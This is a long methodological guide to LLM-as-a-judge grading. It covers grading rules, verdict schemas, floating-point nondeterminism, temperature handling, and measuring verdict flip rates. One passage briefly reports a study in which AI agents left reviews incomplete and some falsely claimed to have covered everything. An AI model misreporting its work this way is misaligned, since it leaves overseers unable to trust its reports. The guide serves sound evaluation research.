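Each of these verdicts correctly applies the written rules. "7.2 mm" differs from the reference at two decimal places but is within 1% of it. "Belgium" fails under the CoSineVerifier prompt, which requires a candidate to match all the listed references if they mean different things. The CompassVerifier rulings accept a match with any one of them unless the question asks for all. The last candidate gives the right speed, but both prompts penalise a response that stops mid-sentence.

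The second score is 50% if the invalid answers count as failures and 67% if the researcher leaves them out.

The effect is smaller in a real benchmark, where most answers are not borderline. If one answer in ten were borderline, in the same mix as in the table, and invalid answers counted as failures, switching rules would move the score by 2.5 points. A model that rounds heavily loses more than others under the two-decimal rule, which could change a close ranking.

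Zheng and colleagues measured how switching to a different grading prompt changes judges' accuracy, meaning their agreement with fixed human labels. On the hard questions from Yan and colleagues, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 75.4% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 85.9% to 79.5% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. On Zheng and colleagues' own benchmark, the same change raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 70.3% to 78.1%. Because the labels are fixed, a judge could lose accuracy by correctly following rules that differ from the labellers', as well as by making mistakes.

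### Writing a rule that settles the case

A useful rule gives a figure where one is needed, says which answers it applies to, and has an example on each side of the line. These rules would settle most of the cases above:

| Case | Rule | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Convert before comparing. Require a unit unless the question names one. | "16" for "how many kilometres?" | "16" for "how far?" |
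| Rounding | Allow 1% for measured or calculated quantities. Years, dates and counts must match exactly. | 7.2 for 7.16 | 1998 for 2018 |
| Detail | The answer must give everything the question asks for. | "December" for "in which month?" | "December" for "on what date?" |
| Several answers | Grade the answer the response settles on. If it doesn't choose, reject it. | "December 21. No, December 20." | "December 20 or 21" |
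| Extra claims | Reject an answer if it comes with a false claim about the thing asked. | a slip in the working | a second, wrong name |
| Cut-off response | If it states a final answer before it stops, grade that answer. | "The speed is 45 m/s. As a check," | "The speed is therefore" |

Another benchmark might reasonably choose different rules. A chemistry exam, for example, might require every unit. When two rules can apply to the same response, the instructions also need to specify which comes first. Under the SCI-Verifier prompt, the judge checks for an unfinished response before comparing answers, so a complete answer followed by half a sentence gets the third label.

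It is often easier to make the question more specific than to write a rule for borderline answers. SimpleQA's question about *Cry Pretty* asks for the day, month and year, so "October 2018" is incomplete. Another option is to drop the item, as Liu and colleagues did with proofs, open-ended questions and numerical answers whose acceptable margin was unclear. This makes the human labels more trustworthy, but a judge's accuracy on the remaining items is weak evidence of how well it will grade the kinds they removed.

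Knowing where judges disagree helps in deciding which rules to write first. Feng and colleagues had three models each grade 1.14 million responses three times, and kept the more than 63,000 on which the nine verdicts differed. Language models then sorted these into 15 types. The largest was calculation errors, at 25.1%, which grading rules can't do much about. Incomplete answers made up 16.0%, rounding and interval endpoints 7.8%, and faulty questions or references 6.0%. Refusals made up only 1.4%, wrong extra claims 0.7% and cut-off responses less than 0.1%. The shares will differ for other questions and models, and a low limit on response length would produce many more cut-off answers.

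### When to add a third label

A third label, besides correct and incorrect, is useful when a response gives little evidence of whether the model could answer the question. If the response hit a length limit, the researcher can raise the limit and run the question again. Refusals may be worth reporting separately, because declining to answer is often better than guessing. A damaged reference answer needs to be fixed regardless of how the model responded.

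Liu and colleagues put all of these under one label, "invalid", though in two of their prompts they also ask the judge to say whether the response was incomplete, repetitive or a refusal. Their annotators marked items with damaged references as invalid, but in all four prompts they tell the judge that the reference is always correct and that it must never question it, so a judge that obeys can't give that label. A separate field for flagging suspicious references would solve this without letting the judge overrule the reference in its verdict.

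A separate label for invalid answers also gives the judge another distinction to get wrong. When Liu and colleagues counted invalid answers as incorrect, GPT-4.1 averaged 81.1% accuracy and GPT-4o averaged 76.4%. When the models had to label invalid answers separately, those averages fell to 74.4% and 67.7%, though only about 7% of the test answers were invalid. General-purpose models often failed to detect repeated text or a missing ending, while the largest CompassVerifier model, which was trained to detect invalid answers, lost only 1.4 points. Ordinary code can detect some of these cases more reliably. The software that runs a model usually records whether the output reached its length limit, and Liu and colleagues used a string-matching script to find repetition.

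### Keeping a log of rulings

No one can think of every borderline answer in advance, so people have to add rules as they read real ones. Liu and colleagues asked their annotators to write a reason for each label, then grouped the reasons into more than 30 patterns, each with a situation and a verdict. For instance, a formula equivalent to the reference is correct, unless the question asked for a simplified form and the answer isn't fully simplified.

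A log for a smaller project can be a spreadsheet with one row per ruling. Each row needs the question, the reference answer, the candidate answer, the verdict, a one-sentence reason, the date and the rule that the ruling added or changed. The reason matters most, because it lets someone apply the ruling to the next answer. Answers that two reviewers disagree on are good ones to log.

Two rulings can conflict when both apply to the same response. In the CompassVerifier list, a response that asks for more information is invalid, while one that reasons at length and then declares the question unanswerable is incorrect. A response that works through a problem and concludes "there is not enough information" could fit either description. Whoever keeps the log should check for such conflicts whenever they add a row. After changing the rules, they should also regrade every model's answers and give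 the rules a new version number. Otherwise, two models' scores may be based on different rules.

### Asking for a verdict that code can read

Many prompts are unclear even about how the judge should reply. The general CompassVerifier prompt asks for the letter A, B or C "with no text around it", but soon afterwards asks for the word CORRECT, INCORRECT or INVALID. The longest prompt from Thakur and colleagues requires a single word, "correct" or "incorrect", but also allows "maybe correct" when the judge is in doubt. That option came from the guidelines for human graders, where it sent the answer to a second review. In an automated run, it may produce a reply that the code is not written to handle. Code can also misread a clear reply if it searches for "correct", which also appears inside "incorrect".

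A schema removes most of this trouble. It lists the fields a reply must contain and the values each field may take, and many model providers can force a reply to fit it. For a judge, the fields might be the extracted final answer, a short reason, a verdict limited to three values, and a flag for a suspicious reference answer. Putting the reason before the verdict lets the judge work through the comparison first.

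The clearest figure on unreadable verdicts comes from *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), a study mainly about how often verdicts change between identical runs. It used preference judging, with A, B and tie as the possible verdicts. In one pilot study, the judge replied in free text and code then searched the reply for the verdict. About 24% of the verdicts from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were unreadable. For the main study, Ayyagari enforced a schema for the Gemini judge and had the Claude judges submit verdicts through a tool with fixed options, keeping the free-text search as a fallback.

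The 24% rate comes from one judge in a pilot, with a prompt that Ayyagari had adapted, so it is not typical. The benchmark's standard prompt asks for the letter inside double square brackets, which code can find easily. A plain "A" is harder to pick out because it is also an English word. A judge that only has to write "correct" or "incorrect" may do much better.

Even a lower rate of unreadable verdicts can distort a score, depending on how the code handles them. If 24% of verdicts were unreadable and the code counted them all as incorrect, a model whose true score was 80% would get about 61%. Leaving them out is safe only if they would have been "correct" as often as the rest, but long or difficult cases may well be over-represented among them. It is better to ask the judge again and report how many verdicts are still missing.

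Small judges trained on one format may not work with another. Liu and colleagues gave two specialised judges, xVerify and one from Tencent, the prompt that Yan and colleagues published with VerifyBench. Both completely failed to follow its instructions, and the results table has no scores for them. Anyone who changes the output format of such a judge should first run a few dozen answers and check that the verdicts are readable.

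## Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same verdict

A judge at temperature zero can mark the same answer correct on one run and incorrect on the next, even with clear grading rules and a schema, because the scores it computes for each token can shift slightly between runs.

Temperature zero is still worth using where the model supports it. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

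### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most fractions in floating point, a format with a fixed number of significant digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, illustrates this with a format of three significant digits. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but the computer stores it as 1,250.

Since every addition can round, the order of the additions matters. In the arithmetic that ordinary Python code uses,

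$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because 0.1 is too small to change the last stored digit of $10^{20}$. If the two large numbers cancel first, the result is 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose exact total is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

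Language models often run in a much coarser format, BF16, which stores only 128 different values between 1 and 2. The next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If the computer adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and it does so again after adding 0.0027. FP32, a format with twice as many bits, gives the same total in both orders.

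A model computes its score for each token from a very large number of sums like these. If the order of addition changes, the score usually changes slightly.

### How other people's requests change the order

A GPU, the type of chip that runs most models, has many cores that work in parallel and finish at unpredictable times. The standard software combines their results in a fixed order, so a server that receives exactly the same set of requests returns exactly the same output. In one test, the same GPU multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times and gave exactly the same result every time. Thinking Machines Lab argues that the cores' unpredictable timing does not cause the changing order when a model runs, although this is a common explanation and the one Yuan and colleagues give. The experiments by Yuan and colleagues don't contradict the lab's argument, because they compared different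 hardware and batch sizes rather than repeating a run under identical conditions.

To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes with how busy the server is. In a large batch, each core can add up all the numbers for one request. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a request's sum among several cores. For a sum of 100 numbers, one core might add them all from first to last, or five cores might add 20 each and then combine the five totals.

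The score a judge gives to "correct" can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server, even though nothing from their requests is added to the judge's. The same problem occurs on CPUs and on Google's TPUs.

Caching can also change the order in which numbers are added. Prompts to a judge usually start with the same page of instructions, so a server may save its work on that page and reuse it. Thinking Machines Lab describes software that processes tokens in blocks of 32. A prompt of 128 tokens fills four blocks when processed all at once. If 80 tokens are already in the cache, some software handles those in three blocks and the remaining 48 in two. Five blocks group the numbers differently from four, so a judge's first request may get slightly different scores from an identical request a minute later.

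### When a small shift changes the verdict

Suppose a judge must reply with A for correct or B for incorrect, and gives them the scores $s_A$ and $s_B$. If all other tokens are very unlikely, the probability of A is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

At temperature zero, the judge replies A if $s_A$ is the larger score. A change in rounding can flip the verdict only if it reduces the gap between the scores by more than the gap itself.

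The invented scores below show this for two answers to SimpleQA's question about the album *Cry Pretty*. The reference answer is "October 23, 2018". In the second run, each answer's score for A falls by 0.125 and its score for B rises by the same amount.

| Candidate answer | Run | Score for A | Score for B | Probability of A | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | 1 | 20.125 | 20.000 | 53% | correct |
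| October 2018 | 2 | 20.000 | 20.125 | 47% | incorrect |
| 23 October 2018 | 1 | 24.000 | 17.000 | 99.91% | correct |
| 23 October 2018 | 2 | 23.875 | 17.125 | 99.88% | correct |

The shift is realistic for BF16, where neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Yuan and colleagues report a similar case in a real model. In one run, its most likely next words were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The first pair corresponds to a score difference of 0.125 and the second to almost none, so a single rounding step could explain the change.

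For a judge that replies with one letter, rounding therefore matters mainly for borderline answers such as "October 2018".

### Why long reasoning diverges more often

A judge that writes out its reasoning has many more chances to diverge. If each token has a probability *p* of changing between two runs, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one change in *n* tokens is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

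If *p*, the chance that any one token changes between runs, is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one change is 0.1% for a single-letter answer and 39% for 500 tokens of reasoning. In practice, near-ties between tokens are not spread evenly through the text, but the probability still grows quickly with length. After the first change, the model is continuing a different text, so further differences become likely.

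Thinking Machines Lab tested this on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. At temperature zero, the model answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, writing 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

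The test covers one prompt on one model, and it counts different texts rather than different verdicts. Both descriptions of Feynman's birthplace are true. A judge could likewise word its reasoning in 80 ways and still reach the same verdict every time. The results show how easily long outputs diverge, but measuring how often verdicts change requires grading the same answers repeatedly.

Yuan and colleagues looked at whether final answers change. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature zero on 12 server set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They then calculated the standard deviation of each model's score across the 12. Some of the results, in percentage points, were:

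| Model | Benchmark | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (non-reasoning) | AIME 2024 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (non-reasoning) | MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |

FP16 is another 16-bit format, which stores fractions more precisely than BF16. The 9.15 points on AIME 2024 amount to fewer than three answers, because the test has only 30 problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's score varied by about one point.

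The texts changed much more than the scores. On MATH500 in BF16, more than 90% of the reasoning model's responses differed somewhere between set-ups, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The reasoning models often had two nearly tied candidates for the next token, so rounding was more likely to change their output.

The models in these experiments were solving problems rather than judging answers. A judge that reasons before giving a verdict uses the same arithmetic, so its verdicts can vary too. They may vary less, because comparing an answer with a reference usually takes less reasoning than solving a competition problem.

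### Servers that return the same output every time

Programmers can prevent batch effects by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on the GPU, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab ran the Feynman prompt with kernels like these, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Making the server deterministic also makes it slower. In a separate test with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on one GPU, the ordinary server produced 1,000 short texts in 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 62% longer than the ordinary server.

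SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running models, now has a deterministic mode based on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports tests in which prompts ran 50 times in batches of varying size. One prompt produced 18 different outputs in normal mode, while every prompt produced only one in deterministic mode. Deterministic mode increased running time by 34% on average with its two fastest attention programs, and by up to 55% with a third. In version 0.5.3 or later, users can turn it on by starting the server with the option "--enable-deterministic-inference".

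At launch, the mode did not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, and LMSYS had only confirmed that it worked on one or two GPUs. These limits ruled out many of the largest open-weight models. They matter less for answer matching, because a small judge, such as the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 that Chandak and colleagues tested, can do it well and fits on one GPU.

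A deterministic server can still give a different verdict after someone replaces its GPUs or updates its software. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), earlier systems guarantee identical results only on one type of GPU. The paper introduces ReproFuse, which aims for identical results across different types by using only operations that follow a common rounding standard. As of September 2026, researchers could get repeatable verdicts from their own server with existing software, but were still working on repeatability across different GPUs.

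Greater precision also makes near-ties less likely to flip, although a fixed order of addition stops batch effects completely. Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for anyone who reports a single run at temperature zero, but it takes twice as much memory and time as BF16. Their own method, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of responses diverged with it.

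The simplest way to get repeatable verdicts is to send requests to a private server one at a time, with caching off. The batch size then never changes, so the same hardware and software should return the same verdicts. This is slow, but it may be good enough for a few hundred answers.

People who use a judge through a company's API have none of these options, because they can't choose the kernels or see the batch size. Many APIs let users set a seed, the starting number for the random draw. A seed does nothing at temperature zero, because there is no draw. At higher temperatures it makes the draws repeatable, but the probabilities can still shift. In *Content generation parameters*, Google Cloud promises only a "best effort" to repeat a response when the seed is fixed. On a deterministic SGLang server, the same prompt and seed give the same output at any temperature.

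Making the judge deterministic does not make a close verdict more trustworthy. A deterministic server would always give "October 2018" the same label, but with A at 53% and B at 47%, a small change to the prompt might reverse it. Repeatable verdicts are useful for finding bugs and checking published scores. But they hide the near-ties that varying verdicts would reveal, so it helps to find the borderline answers before switching to a deterministic mode.

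### Settings that never reach the model

Sometimes a judge's verdicts vary much more than rounding would cause, because the temperature was never zero. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined aisev, the open-source safety evaluation software from Japan's AI Safety Institute. Aisev did not send a temperature when it called its judge, so the provider used its default of 1.0. Some borderline answers passed in only about half of 20 identical runs.

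Tamba then set the temperature to zero. The verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed between runs, even with top-k set to 1, which limits the software to the most probable token. Rounding can change which token is most probable. Tamba tested items near the judge's decision boundary, so verdicts on most answers would probably change less often.

A researcher can also set the temperature to 0 and have other software drop the setting. *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (Agno, 2026) describes such a bug in Agno's software, which passes requests to Claude models. The code included the temperature only if Python treated it as true, which Python does for 0.1 but not for 0. The code therefore left out a temperature of 0, and the model ran at a default near 1.0.

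Services that pass requests on to other companies' models have defaults too. OpenRouter's *Parameters* documentation, for example, lists a default temperature of 1.0 for requests that don't set one.

### New models without a temperature setting

Newer Claude models no longer accept a temperature of zero, but secondary sources differ on what happens when a request includes one. OpenRouter says that Claude Opus 4.7 silently ignores the setting, while Real Python, a programming site, reports that Anthropic rejects it.

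Anthropic's *Model deprecations* confirms that its own API rejects the temperature setting. The API version dated 21 October 2026 removes temperature, along with top-k and top-p, two settings that limit which tokens the software may choose, and returns an error if a request includes any of them. Under earlier API versions, models from Claude 4.7 onwards return the error for any value other than the default. OpenRouter's account can still be right for its users, because OpenRouter may drop the setting before passing the request to Anthropic.

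An error stops the run, but if the setting is silently ignored, a researcher may report temperature zero for a judge that ran at the default temperature.

Updating Anthropic's programming libraries can also break a judge that uses an older model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepts a temperature under the earlier API versions, but new releases of the libraries, starting with version 2.0.0 for Python, use the October API by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. Every request could therefore fail until the researcher removes the temperature or selects the earlier API version.

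OpenAI's reasoning models have a similar restriction. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user who set GPT-5 nano's temperature to 0.1 got an error stating that the model supports only the default value of 1. OpenAI also warns in its API reference that support for settings can differ by model, so a script that works with one judge may fail with another.

Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore the temperature setting, according to Vincent Schmalbach, a software developer who cites Google's migration guide. EvoLink, which sells access to models, quotes Google as saying that future generations will return an error if a request includes the setting. Gemini 4, a later generation, may already do this.

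To check whether the temperature setting works, a researcher can grade one borderline answer 20 times at temperature zero and 20 times at temperature 2. If the setting works, the verdicts should vary more at 2. If they vary about as much at both, the setting may not be reaching the model.

Without temperature zero, the verdict is again drawn at random. If a provider samples at temperature 1, the judge in the table above would mark "October 2018" incorrect 47% of the time, even with perfect arithmetic. Rounding then has little effect on repeatability, and the practical remedy is to grade each answer several times.

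Reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers, is the main setting left. Its default can change between models. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* gives a default of medium, whereas Claude Opus 5 used high. If a script doesn't set the effort, such an upgrade would change how much the judge reasons without raising an error.

Users also can't turn off reasoning in Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic warns that reasoning counts towards the limit on reply length. If a script expects a single letter and allows only a few tokens, the model can use them all on reasoning and return no verdict. Some scripts force the model to use a particular tool so that verdicts come back in a fixed form. Both models reject such requests, and Anthropic recommends a schema instead.

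### When a judge's model disappears

A dated model version only helps while the provider keeps it running. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. On September 30, 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it did so on November 30. It will retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027, after which requests to that model on Anthropic's own API will fail. Cloud companies that offer the same models may retire them earlier or later.

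Anthropic lists among the downsides of retiring models that they are no longer available for "ongoing and comparative studies". A leaderboard that adds new models for several years will probably still be running when its judge is retired. If its maintainers have saved every candidate answer, they can regrade them all with a new judge and keep the scores comparable. An open-weight judge avoids the problem because researchers can keep a copy of the model.

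### What to fix and what to record

The most useful record is a log of each request exactly as it leaves the computer, together with the full reply. It would show, for example, if a request was missing its temperature setting of 0. It can't show what a service such as OpenRouter does with the request afterwards, so it is safer to send requests directly to the model's developer.

| Item | What to fix | What to record |
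|---|---|---|
| Judge model | a specific version rather than an alias | full name, provider, date of each run, announced retirement date |
| Temperature | zero, if the model accepts it | the value sent, or that the model doesn't accept one |
| Reasoning effort | an explicit level | the level, and whether reasoning was on |
| Reply length | enough room for reasoning and a verdict | the limit, and how many replies reached it |
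| Seed | one value, if the judge samples and the API supports it | the value |
| Software | API version, library version and any service in between | all three |
| Prompt and grading rules | one version for all the models under test | the full text and its version number |
| Code that reads the verdict | one version, with a rule for unreadable replies | the code, and the number of unreadable replies |
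| Candidate answers | one saved file, graded again in every repeat run | the file |
| Saved verdicts | off for repeat runs, so that the software doesn't return an old reply | whether it was on |
| Private server | deterministic mode, number format, GPU type and number of GPUs | the same, plus the server software's version and its caching setting |

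## Measuring how often verdicts change on identical runs

A researcher who has fixed the judge's settings and saved the candidate answers can measure the remaining variation by grading them several times. Researchers count changed verdicts in different ways, so one study's "flip rate" can be twice another's for the same verdicts.

### Counting the changes

Ayyagari counts over pairs of runs. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and an answer's flip rate is the share of those pairs in which the two verdicts differ. If *a* out of *R* runs mark the answer correct, it is

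$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{a(R-a)}{R(R-1)/2}$$

Suppose one of ten runs marks "October 2018" correct and the other nine mark it incorrect. That run differs from the other nine, so 9 of the 45 pairs of runs disagree and the flip rate is 20%. With an even split, 25 of the 45 pairs disagree and the flip rate is 56%.

An even split among ten runs gives a flip rate above 50% because each run differs from five others and matches only four. Most sets of ten fair coin tosses split less evenly, and the average flip rate over all sets is 50%, the chance that any two tosses differ. In general, if a judge marks an answer correct with probability *p*, the expected flip rate is $2p(1-p)$.

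The judge's overall flip rate is the average flip rate over all the answers. It equals the share of answers whose verdict ever changed multiplied by the flip rate among those answers. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged one benchmark ten times, the verdict changed at least once for 12.5% of answers, and the flip rate among those was 39.6%, so the overall flip rate was 4.9%.

The share of items whose verdict changes at least once grows with the number of runs. An answer that a judge accepts 95% of the time has a 23% chance of getting both verdicts in five runs and a 40% chance in ten, though its expected flip rate is 9.5% in both cases. This share is therefore directly comparable only between studies that used the same number of runs.

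In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) defines "flip rate" as the share of runs that disagree with an item's most common verdict. This gives lower figures than counting the share of pairs of runs that disagree. For ten runs, a 9 to 1 split gives 10% instead of 20%, and an even split gives 50% instead of 56%.

### Judges of correctness

Most published studies that re-run a judge use preference judging, and there is little data on plain answer matching. The closest evidence comes from judges that decide whether a single response meets a stated requirement.

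*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested Jev, a "decision model" that gives a probability with its verdict. Jev checked chemistry answers against individual rubric criteria five times. Depending on how the prompt framed the choice, 2.9% or 3.3% of the verdicts changed at least once. All the changes were in cases where Jev's average probability for "met" was between 40% and 60%.

Luna, an ordinary language-model judge in the same study, was less consistent. It graded 82 cases twice and gave different verdicts on 11, a flip rate of 13%. This was a spot check on different material, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 22%.

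*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) has a larger sample. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.8, read the output of agents that had left a review incomplete and decided whether each had admitted the gap, failed to mention it or falsely claimed to have covered everything. The judge graded 774 cases eight times each and gave the same verdict all eight times on 705 of them (91.1%). A single verdict matched the most common one for its case 97.7% of the time, which implies a flip rate of 3% to 4% between pairs of runs.

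In 43 of the 69 cases with mixed verdicts, the verdicts differed on whether the agent had claimed full coverage or had just not mentioned the gap. A clearer grading rule might settle many of these.

*Reliability without Validity* includes tests on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers labeled by which answer is objectively correct. Sixteen judges ran three to five times per pair, at temperature zero and with caching off. Their average test–retest reliability, meaning a judge's agreement with itself, was 0.911, compared with 0.943 on MT-Bench, where the labels are people's preferences. Having an objectively correct answer evidently doesn't guarantee steadier verdicts, at least when the problems are hard.

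Tamba's safety grader is another single-answer judge, and it returns pass or fail. Tamba made 690 calls across two providers, three model tiers and five sampling configurations. Tamba chose all seven test items because they were borderline, so the one or two whose verdicts kept changing at temperature zero can't be used to estimate a flip rate for a whole benchmark.

### What the preference studies add

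Ayyagari ran the most detailed study. Four judges compared saved answers from ten models with those of a fixed baseline model, judging each pair ten times at temperature zero. The prompts came from Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), two benchmarks of open-ended requests. Any change between A, B and tie counted as a flip.

| Judge | Arena-Hard: flip rate | Among items that changed | AlpacaEval 2: flip rate | Among items that changed |
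|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 34.0% | 0.24% | 35.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | 39.8% | not completed | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 39.6% | 5.29% | 39.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 37.8% | 9.71% | 40.3% |

The overall rates differ by a factor of about 40 on Arena-Hard, while the rates among items whose verdicts changed are nearly the same. The judges differ in how many items get changing verdicts, but when a judge's verdict on an item changes at all, it tends to change often. Only 26% of Gemini's changing items on Arena-Hard had just one verdict in ten that differed from the rest, and half split 7 to 3 or closer.

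These flip rates are probably too low, because Ayyagari did not disable caching and some of the "new" verdicts may have been stored replies. That could partly explain why Haiku's verdicts were steady. Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning budget the platform allowed, and a larger budget could raise or lower its flip rate.

Yagubyan measured the effect of temperature on two small OpenAI judges, using 29 pairs of answers. The judges graded each pair 50 times at temperature 1 and ten times at temperature zero. The figures are shares of runs that disagreed with the majority:

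| Judge | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.9% | 7.9% |

Setting the temperature to zero reduced verdict changes but did not eliminate them. GPT-4.1-mini's verdict still changed between runs on seven of the 29 pairs, and on one of those its verdicts split evenly.

These numbers are hard to apply to other tasks for two reasons. Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were similar in quality, which are the hardest to separate. The order of the two answers also varied at random between runs, so the runs were not strictly identical, and some flips may reflect a preference for whichever answer came first. A judge that grades one answer at a time doesn't have that problem. At temperature 1 the median pair had a flip rate of only 4% or 6%, so a minority of pairs produced most of the flips.

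Scores on a scale vary as well. In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) had five models score answers from a company chatbot between 0 and 1 for relevance, accuracy and completeness, without a reference answer. Each model repeated the scoring ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at temperature 1. At 0, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost exactly the same scores every time and the two GPT models became more consistent, but the two Claude models hardly did. Claude Haiku 4.5's completeness scores varied more at 0 than at 1.

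The same Haiku model gave nearly constant verdicts in Ayyagari's study. A score between 0 and 1 can take more values than a choice between A, B and tie, and "completeness" is a vaguer criterion than "better". Either of these, or caching, could explain the difference. A flip rate therefore applies to a judge on a particular task and needs to be measured again when the task changes.

### Why the average hardly moves

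Many verdicts can change between runs with little effect on the overall score, because some go from correct to incorrect while others go the other way. If a judge with a flip rate of 5% grades 1,000 answers twice, about 50 verdicts will differ, with roughly 25 changes in each direction.

The size of the leftover effect follows from the flip rate. An answer that the judge accepts with probability *p* adds $p(1-p)$ to the variance of the number accepted, which is half its expected flip rate. If *F* is the overall flip rate, *n* the number of answers, and changes on different answers are independent, the standard deviation of the score between runs is

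$$\sqrt{\frac{F}{2n}}$$

If 5% of verdicts change between two identical runs, a score on 1,000 answers has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points from those changes. The choice of questions adds a larger standard error, about 1.3 points for a score of 80%.

Measured results are similar in size. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Jev's accuracy on the chemistry answers had a standard deviation of 0.36 points over the five passes. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, picking one of the eight verdicts at random for each case changed every main rate by less than a point.

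In *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026) show the same thing across a range of temperatures. They repeated each set-up ten times with two open-weight judges. One of their formats gives the judge a reference answer, so it is fairly close to answer matching, although the labels record choices between responses. The table gives results for that format on 150 MMLU-Pro questions labelled by GPT-5.4. Each cell gives agreement with the labels, then consistency across repeats.

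| Judge | Reasons first? | Temperature 0.01 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | no | 0.69 / 0.99 | 0.68 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 27B | yes | 0.68 / 0.95 | 0.68 / 0.85 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | no | 0.65 / 0.94 | 0.63 / 0.85 | 0.60 / 0.71 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | yes | 0.64 / 0.86 | 0.60 / 0.82 | 0.44 / 0.57 |

Raising the temperature from 0.01 to 1 lowered agreement by at most four points and consistency by up to ten. In every cell, the judge was less consistent when it reasoned before giving its verdict, as one would expect if longer outputs give it more chances to diverge. The sharp drop in the bottom right corner instead occurred because about half of that judge's replies counted as errors.

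An average can also hide the effect of editing the judge's prompt. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, ran GPT-4.1 as a preference judge on 500 prompts under eight sets of instructions, and repeated each set unchanged at temperature zero. When the instructions told the judge to prioritise accuracy, the share of prompts with a changed outcome was 6.7 percentage points higher than in the unchanged reruns, but the overall score barely moved.

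### When a small flip rate still matters

Changes in verdicts between identical runs can reverse the order of two closely matched models. In Ayyagari's study, Gemini's overall ranking was stable. The top model, the top three and the top five were the same in all ten runs, and no model went from beating the baseline to losing to it. But Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B, with win rates of 39.6% and 39.3% on AlpacaEval 2, swapped places in four of the ten runs. This is roughly what the formula above predicts. With 805 prompts and a flip rate of 5.29%, the difference between two models has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so a gap of 0.3 points should reverse in a little over a third of runs.

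Even a small flip rate can reorder two models that are practically tied. Haiku changed only 0.13% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard, but its top five changed in at least 36% of pairs of runs because the models in fifth and sixth place were practically tied. Sonnet 4.5's top three changed in more than half of pairs.

A perfectly repeatable judge would not have resolved most of these close comparisons. On Arena-Hard with Gemini as judge, six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models were too close to separate statistically. All six were still too close when Ayyagari removed the judge's variation from the calculation, because 500 prompts were too few.

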